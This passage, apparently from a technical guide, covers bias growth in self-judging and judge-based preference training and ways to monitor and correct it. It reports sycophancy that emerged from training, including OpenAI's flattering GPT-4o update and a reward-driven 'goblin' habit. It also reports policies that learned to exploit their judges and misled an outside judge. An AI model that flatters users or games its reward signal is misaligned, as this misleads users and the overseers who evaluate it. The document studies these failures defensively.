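| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

After two rounds, the plain loop had dropped by only 0.3 points. The serious decline came in the fourth and fifth rounds. The weaker Llama 2 declined sooner, with accuracy falling from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds. *CREAM* reached 50.5%, but a loop with an outside reward model, which also had access to the correct answers, reached 59.4%. *CREAM*'s regulariser kept the weaker model from collapsing but did not make it a good judge.

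Simply giving the DPO loss less weight did not produce the same benefit, so the softer labels seem to matter. Oddly, the paper lists an average consistency of 0.39 for the first round, and below 0.5 the mixed loss favours the swapped label. Wang, He and colleagues consider the value acceptable, and accuracy still rose. The first comparison had to use a different scoring formula for the initial model, which may partly explain the low agreement.

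Consistency between versions helps against errors that change from round to round, but not against a stable bias. If both versions score the flattering answer higher, the label favoring it gets more weight. The meta-judge in Wu's experiment was very consistent, picking the higher score 98% of the time. Successive versions may also agree only because little has changed between them. *CREAM* tested accuracy on questions with known answers, not length or flattery. Its results show that the loop can avoid a general decline, but not that any particular bias stays small.

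### Pairs from past and future models

Wang, Wang and colleagues identified a different reason that self-rewarding loops stall. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. When GPT-4o-mini, an outside model, scored the answers from their plain loop, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold over four rounds. As the real difference in quality shrinks, the policy has less to learn from, and a small bias can decide more of the pairs.

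Their remedy takes the two answers in each preference pair from different versions of the model. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one from either the initial model or the current policy. The researchers first train a temporary "future" model on these pairs. That model writes new answers, the current policy scores them, and the best one replaces the chosen answer if it scores higher. The current policy then trains on the improved pairs.

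After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 27.9%. Four rounds of plain self-rewarding, which took similar computing power, reached 19.9%. Four rounds without the future model reached 25.7%, so most of the gain came from the old rejected answers.

However, the method may strengthen a bias that has already grown. Suppose 20% of the initial model's answers are flattering, compared with 50% of the current policy's. If every rejected answer comes from the initial model and every chosen one from the current policy, then out of 100 pairs, 40 will have a flattering chosen answer and a plain rejected one, and only 10 will have the reverse. This happens even if the judge ignores tone, because the current policy flatters more often than the initial model. If the current policy wrote both answers in every pair, the same judge would produce 25 pairs of each kind.

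The researchers didn't measure tone. Mean length reached 2,063 characters after two rounds, compared with 1,882 after four rounds of the plain loop. But the win rate was similar with length control (27.9%) and without it (29.4%), so length explains little of the improvement.

Replacing the self-judge with AutoJ, a separate judge model, gave roughly the same results with the 6-billion-parameter version and clearly better ones with the 13-billion-parameter version, in both the plain loop and the new one. On this evidence, a developer with access to a stronger judge has little reason to let the policy judge itself.

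### One bias rises while another falls

Some of the drift in a self-judging loop may not come from the judging. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, mainly trained models to imitate their own earlier output, without preference pairs. They also simulated users who stop contributing when a model serves them badly, so the mix of prompts changed from one generation to the next.

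In one task, Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles, and a classifier counted how many continuations leaned politically right. The simulated users supplied fewer left-leaning articles in each generation. On a balanced test set, the right-leaning share rose from 56% to 63%, 68% and 71% over three generations. In a control run with real articles and the same changing mix, the share reached only 60%, so most of the increase came from training on generated text.

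In log-odds, the share rose by 0.31, 0.22 and 0.15 over the three generations, with each increase about 30% smaller than the one before. A constant effect in each generation would have produced equal increases. Three generations are too few to predict where the share would settle, but the pattern looks more like levelling off than runaway growth. When the researchers restarted each generation from the base model, the share reached 65% in the second generation and then stayed there.

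The bias that fell was the difference in accuracy between easy and hard mathematics problems, but overall accuracy fell too. As an invented example, if a model goes from solving 80% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones to solving 50% and 25%, the gap narrows from 40 points to 25 while the model gets worse at both. An auditor who tracks a gap between two groups should therefore also report the accuracy for each group.

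These results make it harder to tell why a trait grows when a model judges itself, because repeated training on generated text can spread a trait even when no judge favours it. A developer can separate the two causes with a control run in which the preference pairs are labelled at random. If the trait grows only in the real run, the developer can attribute the growth to the judge's choices.

### What the convergence guarantees cover

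In contrast to these mixed results, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the loop's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples per round. The influence of a poor initial model fades exponentially with the number of rounds.

In the theory, an answer's score is the log of its probability under the current policy, so the optimal answer to a prompt is the one that policy is most likely to give. A round fails on a prompt if the new policy gives its most likely answer a probability of one half or less. This definition of error does not depend on people's preferences or factual accuracy.

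The formula for one penalised round shows what this kind of training does. Substituting log π for the score in π × e^(score/β) gives

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

At β = 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to one. This doubles the log-odds between any two answers, which is the coupling formula with k = 1. Likely answers become more likely, and an exact update never changes the order of the answers.

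Suppose a prompt has one flattering answer, a stock phrase with a probability of 20%, and 80 plain answers, each worded differently and with a probability of 1%. The plain answers total 80%, but the flattering one is the most likely single answer. Its probability rises to 83% after one round and above 99.9% after two. Under the theory, this would count as a success on the prompt, because the policy now puts nearly all its probability on the answer that was most likely at the start.

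A biased judge can satisfy all three assumptions. The first is that the class of models includes the ideal solution. The second is that the most likely answer keeps at least some minimum probability, which it does here because it starts at 20% and rises. The third is that the most likely answer is clearly more probable than its nearest rival, and here the probabilities are 20% and 1%. A strong bias may satisfy the last two assumptions more easily than a weak one.

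Fu and colleagues use a "condition number" to measure how ready a policy is for self-rewarding. It is the average value of 1/p, where p is the probability of the policy's most likely answer, so lower is better and 1 is ideal. In the example, it improves from 5 to 1.2 and then to almost exactly 1, while the plain answers disappear. The theorem explains why a loop can become stable and consistent, but not why it would become more helpful.

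It also doesn't directly cover the experiments with prompted judges, in which Yuan's and Wu's models wrote a judgement and gave a score. Those scores could rank an unlikely answer above a likely one, so a good judge could correct the policy's habits and a bad one could introduce new biases.

A developer would need evidence that the model's most likely answers are also its best ones before treating the guarantee as one about quality. Before the first round, people could compare the model's most likely answer to each of a few hundred prompts with another answer sampled from the same model. If people don't prefer the most likely answers, converging on them faster is not an advantage.

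## Detecting bias growth during training

The audit before training shows which biases to expect, and the growth formula roughly predicts how fast they will spread. Four checks after each round measure how they actually spread. All four use a fixed set of at least 1,000 prompts that are kept out of training. The developer saves every policy version's answers to those prompts and, where possible, keeps a working copy of every judge version.

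### Check 1: plot each suspect feature in log-odds

After each round, the new policy answers the fixed prompts, and a detector measures the share of answers with each suspect feature. A simple script can measure length or count emojis, but detecting flattery requires a classifier or a prompted model. The developer converts each share to log-odds and plots it alongside the forecast. In the running example, the forecast is a straight line that rises by 0.7 per round.

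Suppose the measured shares are 20%, 26%, 33% and 44%, which gives steps of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.47. Flattery is growing at about half the forecast speed, as it might if the developer stops each round early. The larger third step could mean that the judge's bias is growing too. A sample of 1,000 answers a round is enough to show that flattery is spreading, but the difference between two successive steps has a standard error of about 0.17, so an increase of 0.13 could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers the standard error is 0.05, and the same increase would be hard to explain by chance.

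An imperfect detector can hide growth. Suppose it catches 80% of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5% of plain ones. If the true share rises from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and 80%, the detector reports 20%, 30%, 43%, 55% and 65%. The true steps are all 0.7, but the measured ones are 0.54, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.42, so steady growth looks as if it is levelling off. People can label a few hundred answers to estimate the two error rates, and the developer can then correct the share:

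true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

These rates may change as the policy's style changes, so people need to label new answers every few rounds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* warns that agreement is especially hard to detect, because a user's opinion is often implicit and a neutral answer can look like mild endorsement.

The overall share can also hide opposite trends, so it helps to plot separate lines for the prompts where the audit found that the judge favours the feature and those where it doesn't.

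OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a bias that grew over several model releases. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. For a word this rare, that is about 1.0 in log-odds, more than a full round's step in the running example. OpenAI did not find how common the word was especially alarming. Mentions then rose even more with GPT-5.4.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that signal scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent there as elsewhere.

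OpenAI then tracked the words over training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt. A developer who tracks a feature only where the judge rewards it would miss its spread elsewhere. By the time OpenAI found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its fine-tuning data contained many of the same words.

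This check's main weakness is that it covers only the features on the developer's list. Goblins were on the list because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include them. Ranking all words and phrases by how much their log-odds have risen since the last round would widen the search, though with thousands of phrases some will rise by chance. The plot also doesn't show why a feature is spreading, or whether the answers are getting worse.

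### Check 2: score old and new answers with both judges

If the judge changes between rounds, a higher average score could come from the judge, the policy or both. To separate them, the developer has the old and new judges each score the old and new policies' answers to the same prompts. For example:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| New judge | 7.4 | 8.6 |

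A developer who looked only at each round's own scores would see a rise from 7.0 to 8.6, or 1.6 points. It has three parts:

- Judge shift: 7.4 − 7.0 = 0.4. The new judge is more lenient towards the same old answers.
- Policy shift: 7.9 − 7.0 = 0.9. The old judge scores the new answers higher.
- Interaction: 8.6 − 7.4 − 7.9 + 7.0 = 0.3. The new judge sees a larger improvement than the old one did, 1.2 points instead of 0.9.

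The leniency cancels out in preference pairs if one judge scores both answers. The interaction matters more because it suggests that the judge has moved towards the policy's new style, and such a shift makes a bias start to grow faster than the constant-judge formula predicts.

However, a judge that spreads its scores more widely would produce the same table. If the new judge gives 1.33 points for every point the old one gave, an improvement of 0.9 becomes 1.2 without any new bias toward the policy's style. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar change when Gemma 4 replaced Gemma 3 as a judge of research proposals. The new version scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old one did, and strong proposals 0.43 higher. A policy that improved from weak to strong would therefore have gained an extra 1.23 standard deviations from the change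 of judge.

To test for a growing style bias, the developer can have the old and new judges score flattering and plain answers that people rated equally good. If scores rise more for the flattering answers than for the plain ones, the judge's bias toward flattery has grown.

Estimating an interaction also takes a larger sample than estimating a simple average, because an interaction combines the errors of four scores. If the interaction varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points, 400 prompts give a standard error of 0.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish an interaction of 0.3 points from zero.

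The same table works for a self-judging loop, with the previous checkpoint as the old judge. The method requires the old judge to stay available, and Sunkavalli lost access to one partway through the essay audit.

The table doesn't show whether the policy shift of 0.9 is a real improvement. The policy trained against the old judge, so it may have learned to exploit a bias that both judges share.

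### How many anchors the check needs

Rescoring the audit's anchor set is a similar check to the old-answers column but takes less work. The answers stay fixed, so if their average score moves by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

Sunkavalli tested this on the five version changes in the essay audit. For each essay, the monitor averaged three scores from each version, then compared the two versions' averages with a paired t-test. With 20 essays, it detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time and raised a false alarm in 4% to 6% of tests when nothing had changed. Detecting the fifth shift, of 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 essays.

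Monitoring agreement with the human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the largest shift (133 points) 77% of the time. It also did not show the direction or size of the shift.

For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size d, the number of anchors needed is roughly

8 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores for the same answer. If s is 0.5 points and the shift is 0.1, that comes to 200 anchors.

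The average score across all anchors can change only slightly even when a bias grows a lot. Suppose 20% of the anchors are flattering and the judge's bonus for flattery doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. The average rises by only 0.1, so the developer would need those 200 anchors to notice. If half the anchors are flattering and the developer compares the change in that half's average score with the change in the other half's, about 35 anchors are enough.

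Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a new version can differ from the old one. They propose an audit of about 200 calls to tell them apart, starting with the most serious:

| What changed | Sign in the anchor scores | Consequence for preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | More than half the scores have the same value, or the judge barely separates sound answers from flawed ones | Many pairs are tied or decided by trivial differences. Don't use the new version. |
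| Ranking | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated scorings by either version | Some pairs get a different winner. Rescore them or keep the old version. |
| Zero point | Scores move up or down but the ranking stays the same | None, if one version scores both answers. |

Their most dramatic case was the move from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2. The new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. The average score also rose, which on its own would look like ordinary leniency. The model wrote a different explanation for each proposal, so a developer who read only the explanations would have missed the failure. On a set of code reviews, it could still tell good work from bad, so anchors have to come from the task the judge will score in training.

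Even anchors from the right task can overestimate or underestimate a shift. The Gemma judge became stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 anchors, half of which the researchers had chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed. On a broader set of 220 proposals, the shift was only 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the shift was smaller on the anchors (0.45) than on the broader set (0.73). An anchor set should therefore include a random sample of the policy's own answers, with some new ones added every few rounds. The old anchors should stay in the set so that rounds can be compared. Zhang and Yang settled their thresholds after seeing most of their data, so a developer should treat those thresholds as starting points.

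### Attributing drift while scores are still coming in

A provider may also change a hosted judge in the middle of a round. Testing for this after every new score makes false alarms more likely. Even ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a way to detect changes in a judge model that continuously monitors a product. It tracks the judge's scores for new answers and, separately, the gap between the judge's scores and human scores on a fixed anchor set. A change in the product can't affect this gap, so if the gap changes, the judge must have changed.

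The anchor monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty, however often someone checks. Li set the overall limit for false alarms at 10% and observed 3%. On the same data, a conventional test repeated after every anchor raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs that had no drift.

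The monitor worked better with more anchors and more frequent rescoring. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient judge. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on a set of assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each set.

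Too few anchors can also cause the system to misidentify the source of a change. When Li simulated a judge that suddenly became much harsher, the system with the smaller anchor set attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the product monitor raised its alarm first. Waiting before deciding helps. With 200 anchors and a wait of up to 300 answers, the system correctly identified a real change, a stricter scoring prompt, in 110 of 120 runs.

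This design would need some changes for use in a training loop. Li's product monitor detects only falling scores, but over-optimisation and growing leniency both raise scores. If the judge and the product change together, the verdict is only "judge", so the developer still needs the two-by-two table. The anchor monitor pools all topics, so it is weak at detecting a judge that has changed on only one. If the developer hosts the judge and updates it only between rounds, a paired test after each round is simpler and probably sufficient.

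Without anchors, a change can be hard to explain afterwards, as it was in Liu's (2026) *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*. Liu studied agents that choose among 11 prompting strategies and use a strategy more often when a judge prefers its answers. Across 122 runs with several judges, Liu measured how much habits learned on one type of task carried over to another, where 0 means no effect and values above 0.5 count as strong. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average was 1.18 in May 2026 and exactly 0 in all eight runs in June, under the same model name.

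Liu attributes the reversal to a silent update. But further runs on 27 June, through a different access provider, again gave strong effects of about 1.0 to 1.25. The effect was also exactly zero in eight runs of a random procedure, which could mean that the judge's verdicts weren't reaching the agent. The study is therefore weak evidence of a silent update, but it gives a good reason to save raw verdicts and rescore anchors with every run.

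### Check 3: ask people about matched pairs

People have to compare the new answers with the old ones to find out whether the new ones are better, because neither of these checks measures that. The raters should see the answers in random order, without knowing which policy produced each one or what the judge decided.

In ordinary pairs, the new policy's answer will more often be the flattering one, so people who enjoy flattery may prefer it. The developer can prevent this by using only pairs in which both answers are flattering or both are plain, and are roughly the same length. If the new answers win 60% of ordinary pairs and 60% of matched pairs, they are probably better in some other way. If they win only 50% of matched pairs, flattery probably explains the gain.

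It takes about 200 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of telling a 60% win rate from 50%. For the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap in win rate between ordinary and matched pairs, it takes about 390 of each. If the judge and the people evaluate the same pairs and disagree on 30% of them, detecting a 10-point gap between their win rates takes about 230 pairs. Halving the gap roughly quadruples each number.

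Matching also uses up prompts. If 20% of the old policy's answers and 67% of the new policy's are flattering, only about 40 prompts in 100 will give a matched pair, so 200 pairs need about 500 prompts. The matched prompts may not be typical, since they are the ones on which both policies used the same tone.

This check protects only against bias toward the features that the developer matched. If people also like confident answers and the developer didn't match for confidence, the new policy's more confident tone will still count as an improvement.

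### Check 4: use judges kept out of training

A judge from outside the training loop is cheaper than people and can score every saved answer. Its approval is weaker evidence of improvement the more likely it is to approve of answers that only seem better.

Suppose the new answers are equally likely to be real improvements or only more flattering. An outside judge approves of real improvements 90% of the time. If it has no bias toward flattery and approves of answers that are only more flattering 20% of the time, its approval raises the probability of a real improvement from 50% to 82%. If it shares the training judge's bias and approves of those answers 80% of the time, its approval raises the probability only to 53%. Disapproval from this biased judge is more informative and lowers the probability to 33%.

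Adding judges that share the training judge's biases wouldn't help much in detecting bias growth, and such judges are common. Most of the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested, including strong ones, had several biases. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a policy that had learned to exploit its training judge also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training.

The developer should also run the feature audit on candidate outside judges and choose one whose bonus for the suspect feature is near zero. The developer must not use that judge's scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, because those decisions would start to select for its biases as well. Even with these precautions, the outside judge can miss a weakness that the audit didn't test.

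### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

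Adding a signal to the reward can reverse the direction of a bias even if no individual judge changes. Suppose the main signal takes off 0.3 points for flattery and user ratings add 0.5. If the two are weighted 80% and 20%, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14 points, but at 60% and 40% it raises the reward by 0.02. The checks therefore need to use the combined reward that the policy trains on, as well as each signal separately.

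The standard evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and had not asked them to look for it. The company chose the positive user results over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

Press accounts describe a stronger warning. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that four employees said users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

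The A/B test could not have settled the question, because users' preference for agreement was part of the problem. Plotting sycophancy across versions might have revealed the increase before release, and so might asking people to compare responses that agreed with the user equally. OpenAI hasn't published how much sycophancy rose or how much each change contributed, so we can't calculate a growth rate from the incident to compare with the formula.

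OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later and began a full rollback on 28 April. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B test results look good.

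## Correcting the judge's scores and labels

A developer who finds a bias can correct the judge's scores before the policy learns from them. Each correction fixes only one kind of error. Researchers have tested many of these methods only on fixed sets of answers, where no policy is learning to exploit the remaining errors.

| Effect | Correction | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a judge model | Subtract an offset measured on anchors | Student essays only |
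| Severity of human raters | Rasch adjustment of their scores | Ratings of summaries only |
| Halo | Score each criterion in a separate call | Student essays only |
| Position bias | Judge each pair in both orders | Static benchmarks and a self-judging loop |
| Length bias | Subtract the estimated effect of length | A leaderboard and policy training |
| Length, formatting, flattery and similar biases | Retrain the judge on contrasting answers | Mostly static benchmarks |
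| Errors peculiar to one judge | Combine several judges | Policy training, with small reward models |

### Calibrating scores on anchors

To correct for severity, the developer has the judge score an anchor set, finds the average gap between its scores and the human ones, and removes that gap from every later score. A slightly more elaborate method, linear equating, also matches the spread of the scores:

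corrected score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

If the judge's scores average 3.2 with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.4, and people's scores average 3.5 with an SD of 0.6, a score of 3.6 from the judge becomes 4.1, because each is one SD above its average.

Sunkavalli tried both methods on the Portuguese essays and measured the error on 400 essays that were not anchors. Without correction, the judges' typical error averaged 191 points out of 1,000. Subtracting the mean gap reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear equating with 100 anchors reduced it to 154, but the difference between the two methods was too small to be sure of. A more flexible method, which matches each percentile of the judge's scores to the same percentile of the human scores, reduced the error only to 178 because it also fitted chance patterns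 in the anchors.

More anchors would hardly reduce the error. An offset estimated from n anchors gives a typical error of s × √(1 + 1/n), where s is the standard deviation of the errors left after a perfect offset. With s at 159, this formula reproduces all three of Sunkavalli's results for the mean offset, and even unlimited anchors would only bring the error down to 159. The remaining error comes from disagreements about particular essays, including mistakes in the human scores.

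These corrections don't help with ordinary preference pairs, because a judge's severity cancels out when the same judge scores both answers. Linear equating can stretch or shrink the gap between two answers but can't reverse their order, and neither can any other correction that uses only the score and keeps higher scores higher. If the judge gives 4.1 to a flattering answer and 4.0 to a better plain one, no such correction can put the plain one first.

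Calibration is worthwhile when the developer uses a fixed cut-off, compares average scores between rounds, or mixes scores from different judges or versions. For example, calibrating Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately on 100 essays removed, on average, the 133-point difference between their scores, though any one calibration was off by about 7 points.

An offset estimated on one task may not work on another. Between the Portuguese and English essays, changes in the judges' severity relative to people ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, so an offset from one set could have made scores on the other worse.

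### Adjusting human scores

In the earlier example of two raters, the harsh rater gave answer A a 3.6 and the lenient rater gave answer B a 3.9, although A deserved 4.0 and B deserved 3.5. Adding 0.4 to the harsh rater's score and subtracting 0.4 from the lenient rater's puts A ahead of B. The many-facet Rasch model makes this adjustment for a whole panel, provided the raters score enough of the same answers.

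*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the model to ratings from an early OpenAI project on RLHF. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. When two raters scored the same summary, they agreed only modestly, with a weighted kappa of .31 for coherence and .50 for factual accuracy.

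T5, which had learned from example summaries, had the highest raw average of the language models, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the raters who scored the new top-ranked model was unusually harsh and tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

The new ranking is a little puzzling, though, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, so a harsh rater should have lowered every model's scores by about the same amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the Rasch model to each source separately because they couldn't estimate a joint model. Separate fits may not put the sources on exactly the same scale. They call the work a proof of concept, and they didn't train a reward model or a policy on the adjusted scores.

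In preference training, adjusting for raters' severity is useful when people score answers one at a time and different people score the two answers in a pair. If each rater compares both answers directly, as Meta's annotators did for Llama 3, there is no severity to adjust for. The adjustment also can't remove a preference for flattery that all the raters share.

The model can also improve an anchor set. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) combines several raters' scores for each essay into a "fair average", the score expected from a rater of average severity. A judge calibrated on these scores is less likely to inherit the harshness of the particular raters who scored its anchors.

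### Scoring each criterion separately

To reduce halo, Sunkavalli had six inexpensive judges rescore 125 essays, with a separate call for each of the five criteria. Their median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six improved.

If we treat those figures as correlations between errors, averaging the five criteria was originally equivalent to averaging about 2.2 independent scores, and afterwards about 3.0. This improvement requires five calls per answer instead of one.

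Scoring each criterion in a separate call may not remove a bonus for flattery. The judge still reads the whole answer every time, so a flattering tone could raise the accuracy score even in a call about accuracy alone. The developer should therefore run the audit's flattery test on each criterion with the new prompts. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* points out that people tend to agree less about separate criteria than about overall quality, so this test may take more human scoring than before.

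Asking judges to compare answers one quality at a time can also reduce self-preference. When Yang, Hu and colleagues prompted judges this way, self-preference fell by 31.5% on average. A reduction of that size would take a judge's preference for its own answers from 20 percentage points to about 14. They did not train a policy on the new verdicts.

### Judging both orders

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3 log-odds, and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. A wins 69% of the time when it is first (log-odds of 0.8) and 45% when it is second (−0.2). The two log-odds average 0.3, so the position bonus cancels exactly. The developer needs the judge's probabilities or several verdicts in each order to calculate this average.

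When the judge gives one verdict per order, a common rule keeps a pair only if the same answer wins both times. Zhou and colleagues used a similar rule to test judges on general benchmarks, counting a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders. Keeping only the consistent pairs also removes the position bonus, but it strengthens the judge's other preferences. If the two verdicts are independent, the log-odds among the kept pairs are the sum of the log-odds in the two orders, 0.6, which is twice the real gap.

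A flattery bonus of 0.5 likewise doubles to 1.0, so the flattering answer wins 73% of the remaining pairs instead of 62%. The quality gap also doubles, so flattery gains no advantage over quality. But if a developer collects extra pairs to replace the discarded ones, both flattery and quality should have more effect in each round.

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, the rule discards every pair whose gap is smaller than the position bonus. A small bonus for style does the most damage in these near-ties, so discarding them is probably a benefit.

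Discarding every pair on which the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers can waste a lot of data. In one test of long answers, this would have removed more than half of the pairs GPT-5.2 judged. Judging both orders also doesn't guarantee that position bias won't grow in a self-judging loop, since it grew in Wu's meta-judge despite this check.

### Subtracting the effect of length

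The best-known correction for length comes from a leaderboard. AlpacaEval compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and uses GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds of beating the baseline = model gap + φ × tanh(length difference / its SD) + instruction term

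The coefficient φ measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on length. The tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further length. The instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. After the formula is fitted, setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rate treats both answers as equally long.

For example, suppose a new policy beats the baseline 62% of the time, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.5. The observed log-odds are 0.49. If we leave out the instruction term, the length term accounts for 0.38 of that, and the remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

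The correction made the leaderboard much harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked one GPT-4 model for detailed answers instead of brief ones, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's correlation with rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this gain could still be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues left applying the method in RLHF to later work.

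Training needs a correction to each answer's score, not to an average win rate. The crudest correction is a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character, which takes an extra half point off an answer that is 500 characters longer than another, whether or not the judge's bias is that large. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) instead estimates how the reward model's scores vary with length and subtracts that trend. The researchers used about 300,000 answers for the estimate, relabelled the preference pairs with the corrected scores, and trained policies on those pairs with DPO.

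*CoLD* (2025) deals with reward models that score the individual steps of a mathematical solution. It supplements a fixed penalty with a learned estimate of the bias, because padding also includes redundant phrases and wordy transitions that a word count doesn't fully capture.

### When the correction removes quality

Longer answers are sometimes better, and a regression of the judge's scores on length can't separate that real quality from the judge's bias. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.2 points of real quality on average, and the judge adds another 0.3 for length alone. The regression estimates an effect of 0.5, and the correction subtracts all of it. An answer that is 100 words longer and 0.2 points better then only ties with the shorter one, and one that is 100 words longer but equally good loses by 0.2. The policy therefore learns to leave out useful detail.

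A better approach is to hold quality constant, which the developer can do with an anchor set by regressing the judge's score minus the human score on length. In this example, the regression gives the correct figure of 0.3. If the human raters also overrate length by 0.1, it gives 0.2, and correcting by that amount leaves 0.1 of the judge's bias in place.

Correcting for length bias is easier in mathematics because the developer knows which answers are right. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) estimates the effect of length on scores separately for correct and incorrect answers, then subtracts it without changing the score gap between the two groups. Long answers in its data were less often correct, so a single trend fitted to all answers would have mixed the effect of length with that of correctness.

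The researchers then trained policies with different amounts of correction. When the reward was a continuous score, the policy exploited any remaining dependence on length, and its answers grew or shrank depending on the amount of correction. Too much correction therefore creates a new bias that a policy can exploit.

Corrections can overshoot on static tests too. *One Bias After Another* reports that attempts to remove length bias have left some reward models preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. Dubois and colleagues were worried about an attack that exploits a similar weakness. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of their correction raised it to 25.9% by attributing the failures to the answers' shortness. Limiting the size of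 φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

Correcting for one feature may shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several unwanted features that tend to occur together, so suppressing one redirects training towards the rest. After any correction, the developer should repeat the whole feature audit, not just the test for the corrected feature.

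### How a small leftover bias grows

The same method works for flattery if the developer can detect it. The specimen audit put the judge's bonus at about 0.5, with a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose the developer subtracts 0.5 from every flattering answer's score and resets the reference model each round, with β at 0.71 as before. If the true bonus is 0.7, a bonus of 0.2 remains, and flattery rises from 20% to 51% in five rounds. It would have reached 97% without the correction, so the correction greatly slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the true bonus is 0.3, the correction overshoots and flattery falls to 6%.

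A detector that misses some flattery causes a more persistent problem. Suppose it catches four-fifths of the flattering answers, always misses the same subtle kind, and never flags a plain answer. At the start, 16% of all answers are detectably flattering and 4% are subtly flattering. The correction cancels the judge's half-point bonus for the first group but not for the second. After five rounds, subtly flattering answers make up 58% of all answers, and both kinds together make up 65%.

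Meanwhile, the flattery rate measured by the detector would fall from 16% to 7%. The developer therefore needs people, or at least a different detector, to check the policy's answers between rounds.

### Training the judge to ignore a feature

The developer can retrain the judge instead of correcting each score. The ideal training data are pairs of answers that differ only in the unwanted feature and are labeled as equally good. Any preference the judge shows within a pair is then an error it can learn from.

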